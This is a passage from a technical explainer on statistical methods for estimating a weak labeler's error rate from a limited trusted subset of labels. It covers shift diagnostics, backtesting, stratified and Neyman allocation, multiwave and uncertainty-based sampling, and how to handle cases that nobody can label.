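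A large gap between the trusted set and the pool can come from different kinds of shift. If 80% of trusted answers are correct but only 50% of the pool's are, the pool may contain harder questions (covariate shift), the project may have selected trusted cases by their true labels (label shift), or the graders may have changed their standard (concept shift). *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate tests for changes in the inputs, the labels, the inputs given the label, and the label given the inputs. Distinguishing the last two requires labeled cases from both sets.

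A user also cannot identify the type of shift by trying a correction and seeing whether it fails. When Afrin and Shihab created covariate shift artificially, estimated importance weights reduced the error as much as the exact weights did. On the real domains, weighting made no difference. The near-perfect domain classifier suggests that this was due to a lack of overlap, though a change in the relation between inputs and truth could produce the same result. A label-shift correction made the probabilities slightly worse on real domains, and Afrin and Shihab conclude that the real shifts were not label shift. However, that correction had only 16 unlabeled cases from each new domain, so the small sample may partly explain the result.

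They also devised a formal rule that rejects a correction only if the gap is larger than changes in the judge's average score and sampling error could explain. It gave no false alarms in simulations, but even with 1,024 labels it caught only 13% of the badly calibrated corrections.

Sixteen labels were more useful for fitting a new correction in the target domain. The new correction made the probabilities worse than the judge's raw ones in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for a standard correction carried over from another domain. Much of this advantage came from the choice of method. The new correction adjusted a single number, and when the same method was carried over from another domain, it made the probabilities worse in only 13% of transfers.

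### Backtesting by difficulty

If nobody can label the hard cases, a user can still test how well a correction extrapolates among the cases people can check:

1. Sort the checkable cases into bands by how hard they are for people to check.
2. Fit the correction on the easiest bands.
3. Predict the error rate in the next band and compare the prediction with the gold labels there.
4. Add that band to the fitting data and repeat until no checkable bands remain.

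The bands should reflect difficulty for people, because that determines which cases go unchecked, and it may differ a lot from difficulty for models.

The test should also skip some bands, because if three bands are uncheckable, predicting one band ahead is easier than the real task. With seven checkable bands, fitting on the first four and predicting the seventh is a fairer test. Kordi and colleagues found that training transferred best to neighboring levels of difficulty and that transfer weakened with distance, so success one band ahead is weak evidence of success three bands ahead.

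A backtest needs many labels. If the user spreads 500 gold labels over seven bands, each band has about 71, and an error rate of 5% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. That is too imprecise to detect a rise of one point per band. Reducing the standard error to one point would require about 475 labels per band.

Accurate predictions for the later checkable bands are evidence that predictions for the uncheckable bands will also be accurate, because many ways of failing would already show up in the checkable bands. For example, if the weak labeler's errors rose faster and faster with difficulty, the predicted error rates for the later checkable bands would probably be too low.

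But passing a backtest doesn't prove that the extrapolation will hold on harder examples. In the earlier example with ten levels of difficulty, a line fitted to the first three levels would pass every backtest up to level 7 and still badly underestimate the errors on the last three.

A weak labeler trained on human judgments may start to fail at the point where people can no longer check the answers, and a backtest cannot detect this because it uses only cases people can check. A failed backtest is more decisive than a passed one, since a user has little reason to trust a correction at level 8 if it already breaks down at level 6.

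## How should the trusted subset be drawn?

A project that hasn't collected its gold labels yet can avoid most of these problems by choosing which cases to label with a random number generator. Each case in the pool gets an *inclusion probability* π, the known chance that it will be drawn. This probability can depend on anything in the case's record, including the weak label. But every case needs a chance above zero, and experts have to label every case that is drawn.

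Selection is then missing at random (MAR) by construction:

P(S=1 | x, ỹ, y, u) = π(x, ỹ)

The user doesn't need to model why some cases were checked, because the file contains the exact selection probabilities. Unrecorded differences in difficulty don't bias the error estimate either. Among the 1,000 look-alike cases, reviewers checked only the easy half and found errors in 10%. A random draw of 200 would include about 100 cases from each half. If experts could label all 200, they would find about 60 errors, which gives the correct rate of 30%.

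If N is the size of the pool and ℓ is 1 for a wrong weak label and 0 for a right one, the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator* of the error rate is

(1/N) × (sum of ℓ/π over the drawn cases)

These are the same inverse-probability weights as before, but the probabilities are known instead of estimated, so the estimate is right on average as long as every probability is positive. The choice of probabilities still affects how much the estimate varies from one draw to the next.

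### Four ways to spend 500 labels

In the running example, the weak labeler is wrong on 5% of the 7,000 easy cases and 45% of the 3,000 hard ones. The variance of the weighted estimate is the sum of W²σ²/n over the groups, where W is a group's share of the pool, σ is the standard deviation of ℓ within the group, and n is its number of trusted labels. For an error rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which gives 0.218 for easy cases and 0.497 for hard ones.

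| Design | Easy labels | Hard labels | Standard error, whole pool | Standard error, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-heavy split, weighted | 450 | 50 | 2.2 points | 7.0 points |
| Simple random sample | about 350 | about 150 | 1.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Proportional strata | 350 | 150 | 1.5 points | 4.1 points |
| Neyman allocation | 253 | 247 | 1.35 points | 3.2 points |

*Stratified sampling* divides the pool into groups (strata) and draws a fixed number at random from each. Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size works better than simple random sampling because the share of hard cases no longer varies by chance. A user who has recorded the difficulty of each case can get nearly the same benefit by reweighting a simple random sample afterwards.

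*Neyman allocation* chooses the number of labels in each group to minimize the variance. One more label in a group lowers the variance by about W²σ²/n². If this reduction is larger for hard cases than for easy ones, moving a label from easy to hard improves the estimate. At the best split the reductions are equal, so n must be proportional to Wσ. Wσ is 0.7 × 0.218 = 0.153 for easy cases and 0.3 × 0.497 = 0.149 for hard ones, so each group gets almost half the labels. A simple random sample would need about 775 labels to match the precision of this split.

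The rule favors groups where errors are hard to predict, which may not be the groups with the most errors. If the weak labeler were wrong on every hard case, a few labels would be enough to establish that.

If reviewers misjudge the difficulty of one case in five, as in the earlier example, Neyman allocation based on their ratings still gives an unbiased estimate, with a standard error of 1.57 points, slightly lower than that of a simple random sample. But a poor allocation can be less precise than simple random sampling. The 450/50 split is unbiased when the cases within each group are drawn at random, but it is the least precise design in the table.

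With a large budget, the formula can allocate more labels to a group than the group has cases (Wright, 2016). For a budget of 7,000 labels, it would allocate about 3,460 to the hard group, which has only 3,000 cases. The project should then label all the hard cases and use the remaining labels on easy ones.

### When hard labels cost more

If a label in a group costs c, the project should compare groups by the reduction in variance per unit of cost, W²σ²/(c·n²). Setting this equal across groups makes n proportional to Wσ/√c.

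Suppose an expert takes 10 minutes to label an easy case and 90 to label a hard one. The split of 253 easy and 247 hard labels would then take about 413 hours. In the same time, the rule that adjusts for labeling time gives about 630 easy labels and 205 hard ones, and the standard error falls from 1.35 to 1.2 points. Hard labels take nine times as long, but the rule divides by the square root of labeling time, so the ratio of hard to easy labels falls only by a factor of three. Longer labeling times therefore justify labeling fewer hard cases, but never omitting them altogether. Even if a hard label took an eight-hour day, about one label in eight would still go to a hard case.

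The calculation needs cost estimates, and these can be badly wrong. *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* describes an audit whose planners thought their estimates could easily be off by a factor of two and possibly by a factor of five. A fixed plan could have run far over budget or left much of the money unspent. Wright (2019), in *Direct Proof of Exact Sample Allocation Optimality with Cost Constraints*, analyzes a plan that avoids this by choosing one case at a time, always from the group where the next label most reduces the variance per unit of cost. Whenever the money runs out, the labels collected so far give the smallest variance possible for what they cost.

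### Sampling in waves

Neyman allocation also depends on the error rates, which the gold labels are meant to estimate. One solution is to label some cases at random first, then use the results to choose the rest. Statisticians call this *two-phase multiwave sampling*. The first phase collects cheap information on every case, such as weak labels, and the second collects gold labels in several waves.

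In the running example, a first wave of 125 random labels would include about 88 easy cases and 37 hard ones, with roughly 4 and 17 errors. That is enough to show that hard cases need more labels. The project could then draw another 165 easy and 210 hard cases to reach the 253/247 split. A very small first wave is risky because a sample of 30 easy cases would contain no errors about one time in five. The formula would then give σ = 0 for easy cases and assign them no further labels, so each group needs a minimum number of labels.

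Waves complicate the statistics because later draws depend on earlier labels. Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, handle this with weights that account for each case's history. If a case had a chance π₁ of being drawn in the first wave and π₂ in the second, its second-wave weight is

1 / [(1 − π₁) · π₂]

The denominator is the probability that a case is not drawn in the first wave but is drawn in the second. They average the waves in proportions fixed in advance, and prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid in large samples. The proof requires every probability to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1. A later wave can also draw cases that an earlier one did not, which many adaptive methods don't permit.

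They tested this on one artificial dataset and on real data about housing, forests and proteins, with 1,000 simulated studies for each quantity they estimated. The first wave drew a quarter to a third of the labels uniformly. Adaptive sampling was as precise as uniform sampling with up to about 1.8 times as many labels. Going from two waves to six helped modestly in some tests, and 26 waves had no visible further benefit. Most projects can therefore probably stop after a handful of waves, which also means experts spend less time waiting for new batches.

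### Sampling where the model is unsure

Instead of dividing the pool into groups, a project can give every case its own probability. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a model's uncertainty to set these probabilities, then combine the drawn labels with the model's predictions in the weighted form of prediction-powered inference. With f(x) as the prediction, the variance of the estimated average label is

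(1/N) · [Var(y) + average of (y − f(x))² · (1/π(x) − 1)]

Trusted labels are most useful where the prediction is likely to be far off, and the best π(x) is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error at x. Suppose the project is estimating the share of true "yes" answers and uses the weak labels as predictions. The squared error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the expected squared error is the error rate, which is 0.05 for easy cases and 0.45 for hard ones. The square roots are about 0.22 and 0.67, so each hard case should be three times as likely to be drawn as each easy one, which gives about 219 easy and 281 hard labels.

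In practice nobody knows these errors in advance, so Zrnic and Candès use the model's own uncertainty or train a second model to predict their size. They report needing over 80% fewer labels in one experiment than a method that doesn't use predictions, so only part of the reduction comes from choosing cases well.

Overconfidence can make this design's estimates unreliable. Suppose a model is almost certain about 300 cases in the pool and gives each a 0.1% chance of being drawn, but 135 of their weak labels are wrong. Most samples will include none of the 135, and their estimates of the error rate will be 1.35 points too low on average. Occasionally a sample will include one, which gets a weight of 1,000 and adds 10 points to the estimate. The average over many samples is still correct, but these cases alone contribute a standard error of about 3.7 points.

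The remedy is a floor under the probabilities. Zrnic and Candès mix the model's rule with uniform sampling:

π_mixed(x) = (1 − τ) · π(x) + τ · (number of labels / size of pool)

*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses the same kind of mixture and states the minimum sampling probability it guarantees. With 500 labels, 10,000 cases and τ = 0.5, every case has at least a 2.5% chance of being labeled, so none can have a weight above 40. The standard error from the 300 overconfident cases drops to about 0.7 points.

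How much to mix uniform sampling with sampling by uncertainty depends on how accurate the uncertainty scores are. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimated approval of a politician's messaging from survey data, using a model trained on few examples. Sampling by uncertainty gave less precise results than uniform sampling. Their method uses an initial batch of labels to estimate the model's errors, allows for those estimates being wrong, and chooses the mixture that does best in the worst case. With a small initial batch, it stayed close to uniform sampling, and it relied more on the model as the batch grew.

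They also tested the method on three text-labeling tasks, using GPT-4o's stated confidence to guide the sampling. It was essentially never worse than uniform or purely uncertainty-based sampling. The theoretical guarantee applies to large samples, and they acknowledge that the method is sensitive to how much error the user allows for. They recommend mixing by multiplication, which worked best in their tests. Unlike the formula above, mixing this way sets no fixed minimum probability, because a probability near zero stays near zero unless the mixture is completely uniform.

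The simplest way to sample with individual probabilities is to flip a separate weighted coin for each case, but then the number of labels varies. With the Neyman probabilities, a plan for 500 labels would usually produce between about 457 and 543. The plain Horvitz-Thompson estimate would have a standard error of about 1.6 points instead of 1.35, because a larger sample pushes the total up. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, recommend redrawing until the sample has exactly the planned size. Redrawing slightly changes each case's chance of inclusion, so the coin probabilities need an adjustment, which their software computes. They prove that in large samples this method is never less precise than separate coin flips. It helps most when the predictions are biased, but it doesn't make up for bad predictions. They too found that a very poor predictor can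 make weighted sampling worse than a simple random sample.

Labeling only the 500 cases where the model is least certain, rather than a random sample, gives every other case an inclusion probability of zero. There is then no overlap, so no weighting can correct the estimate. If half of those 500 weak labels were wrong, the error rate in a pool of 10,000 could be anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5%. The sample would also miss the mistakes the model makes confidently.

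### Measuring errors and training a model need different samples

The shortcut makes more sense when the aim is to train a better model. An estimate has to represent the whole pool, including the cases the model handles well. For training, a trusted label is useful if it changes what the model does, and 95% of the weak labels on easy cases are already right. Zrnic and Candès likewise distinguish their sampling rules from those of *active learning*, which chooses cases to improve a predictor.

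The gains from choosing uncertain cases for training can be small, however. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained a model on weak labels and then on true labels for the cases where it was least certain. At one budget, accuracy was 79%, compared with 77% with randomly chosen cases. At the other budgets there was no difference, and results varied randomly by 1 to 3 points between runs.

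A project that needs labels both to estimate the pool's error rate and to train a model can split them. With 300 random labels under Neyman allocation, it can estimate the error rate with a standard error of about 1.7 points, roughly what a simple random sample of 500 would give. It can choose the other 200 freely for training. It should keep the two sets apart, because Song and colleagues show that confidence intervals come out too narrow when an analyst trains a prediction model on the same labels that later correct its predictions.

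### Better labels or more labels

Money can also be spent on better labels, for example by paying several experts, giving one expert more time or providing AI help. Mallen and Belrose studied the trade-off between quality and quantity for training. They used yes-or-no versions of standard language tests and priced true labels at $1 and weak labels at $0.10. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, produced the weak labels. Llama 3 8B trained on the weak labels first, then on the true ones.

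With $64 or less, buying only weak labels worked best. Between $256 and about $1,000, a mix of weak and true labels worked best, and above that it was best to spend all or nearly all of the money on true labels. At $257, for example, the best mix was 90% weak labels, or roughly 1,200 weak and 135 true ones, and accuracy reached 77%. With $4,097 spent only on true labels, accuracy was 87%.

More capable models seem to need fewer labels. On MMLU, 256 to 1,024 true labels brought out most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge but didn't reliably do so for the 8B model. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten examples. The comparison isn't clean, since OpenAI's fine-tuning service may differ in other ways, but it suggests that buying a few excellent labels makes more sense as models improve.

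These experiments varied the price and accuracy of labels but not the difficulty of the cases. A true label cost the same for every question, and the answers came from existing datasets. Mallen and Belrose say it is unclear how closely their tests resemble work that challenges human experts.

Higher-quality labels are worth the extra effort for estimating an error rate when experts tend to repeat the weak labeler's mistakes. Suppose an expert who sees a wrong weak label on a hard case accepts it 20% of the time and makes no other errors. Checking each case once would give an average estimate of 14.3% for the pool's error rate instead of 17%, and checking more cases this way would not reduce the bias. A majority vote of three experts who judge independently would accept only about 10% of those wrong labels, raising the average estimate to 15.6%. But with 500 expert opinions, three on each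 hard case and one on each easy case, the project could check only about 186 easy cases and 105 hard ones.

| Expert opinions | Typical error, one expert per hard case | Typical error, three experts per hard case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 500 | 3.0 points | 2.3 points |

The typical error here combines bias and chance. With 100 opinions, chance dominates, so labeling more cases helps more than improving the labels, but by 500 the bias matters more. A panel helps less if its members share misconceptions, and an AI assistant built on the same model as the weak labeler could make the bias worse. Hiding the weak label from the experts may remove much of the bias at no cost.

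The project team should decide which cases get extra review before seeing the first expert's answers. If a second expert sees only the cases where the first disagreed with the weak label, the second can correct false alarms but can't catch weak-label errors that the first missed, so the estimated error rate will be too low.

### Drawn cases that nobody can label

Random drawing will select some cases that the experts cannot label. Dropping these cases or replacing them with easier ones recreates the original mismatch between the trusted subset and the weakly labeled data.

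The project should keep each case that nobody can label in the file, along with its inclusion probability, how much effort the experts made and why they stopped. It should also report these cases as a share of the pool, not just of the sample. Suppose the Neyman sample of 253 easy and 247 hard cases includes 47 hard ones that nobody can label. They make up 9.4% of the sample but represent 0.3 × 47/247 = 5.7% of the pool, because the design oversamples hard cases.

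These 5.7 points then go into the worst-case bounds. If the experts find 84 errors among the 200 hard cases they can label, the error rate on hard cases in the sample is between 84/247 = 34% and 131/247 = 53%. With a 5% error rate on easy cases, the pool's rate is between 13.7% and 19.4%. Allowing for sampling error widens this to roughly 11% to 22%. Dropping the 47 cases the experts can't label would give a single figure of 16.1%, which looks more precise than the data justify.

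A second attempt can narrow the range. The project could draw 15 of the 47 at random and give each one a panel of specialists and several days. If the panel settled all 15, each would represent about three of the 47, and the project could replace the worst-case bounds with an ordinary estimate. If it settled only 10, the other 5 would still represent about 1.9% of the pool, so the bounds would be about 1.9 percentage points wide before sampling error.
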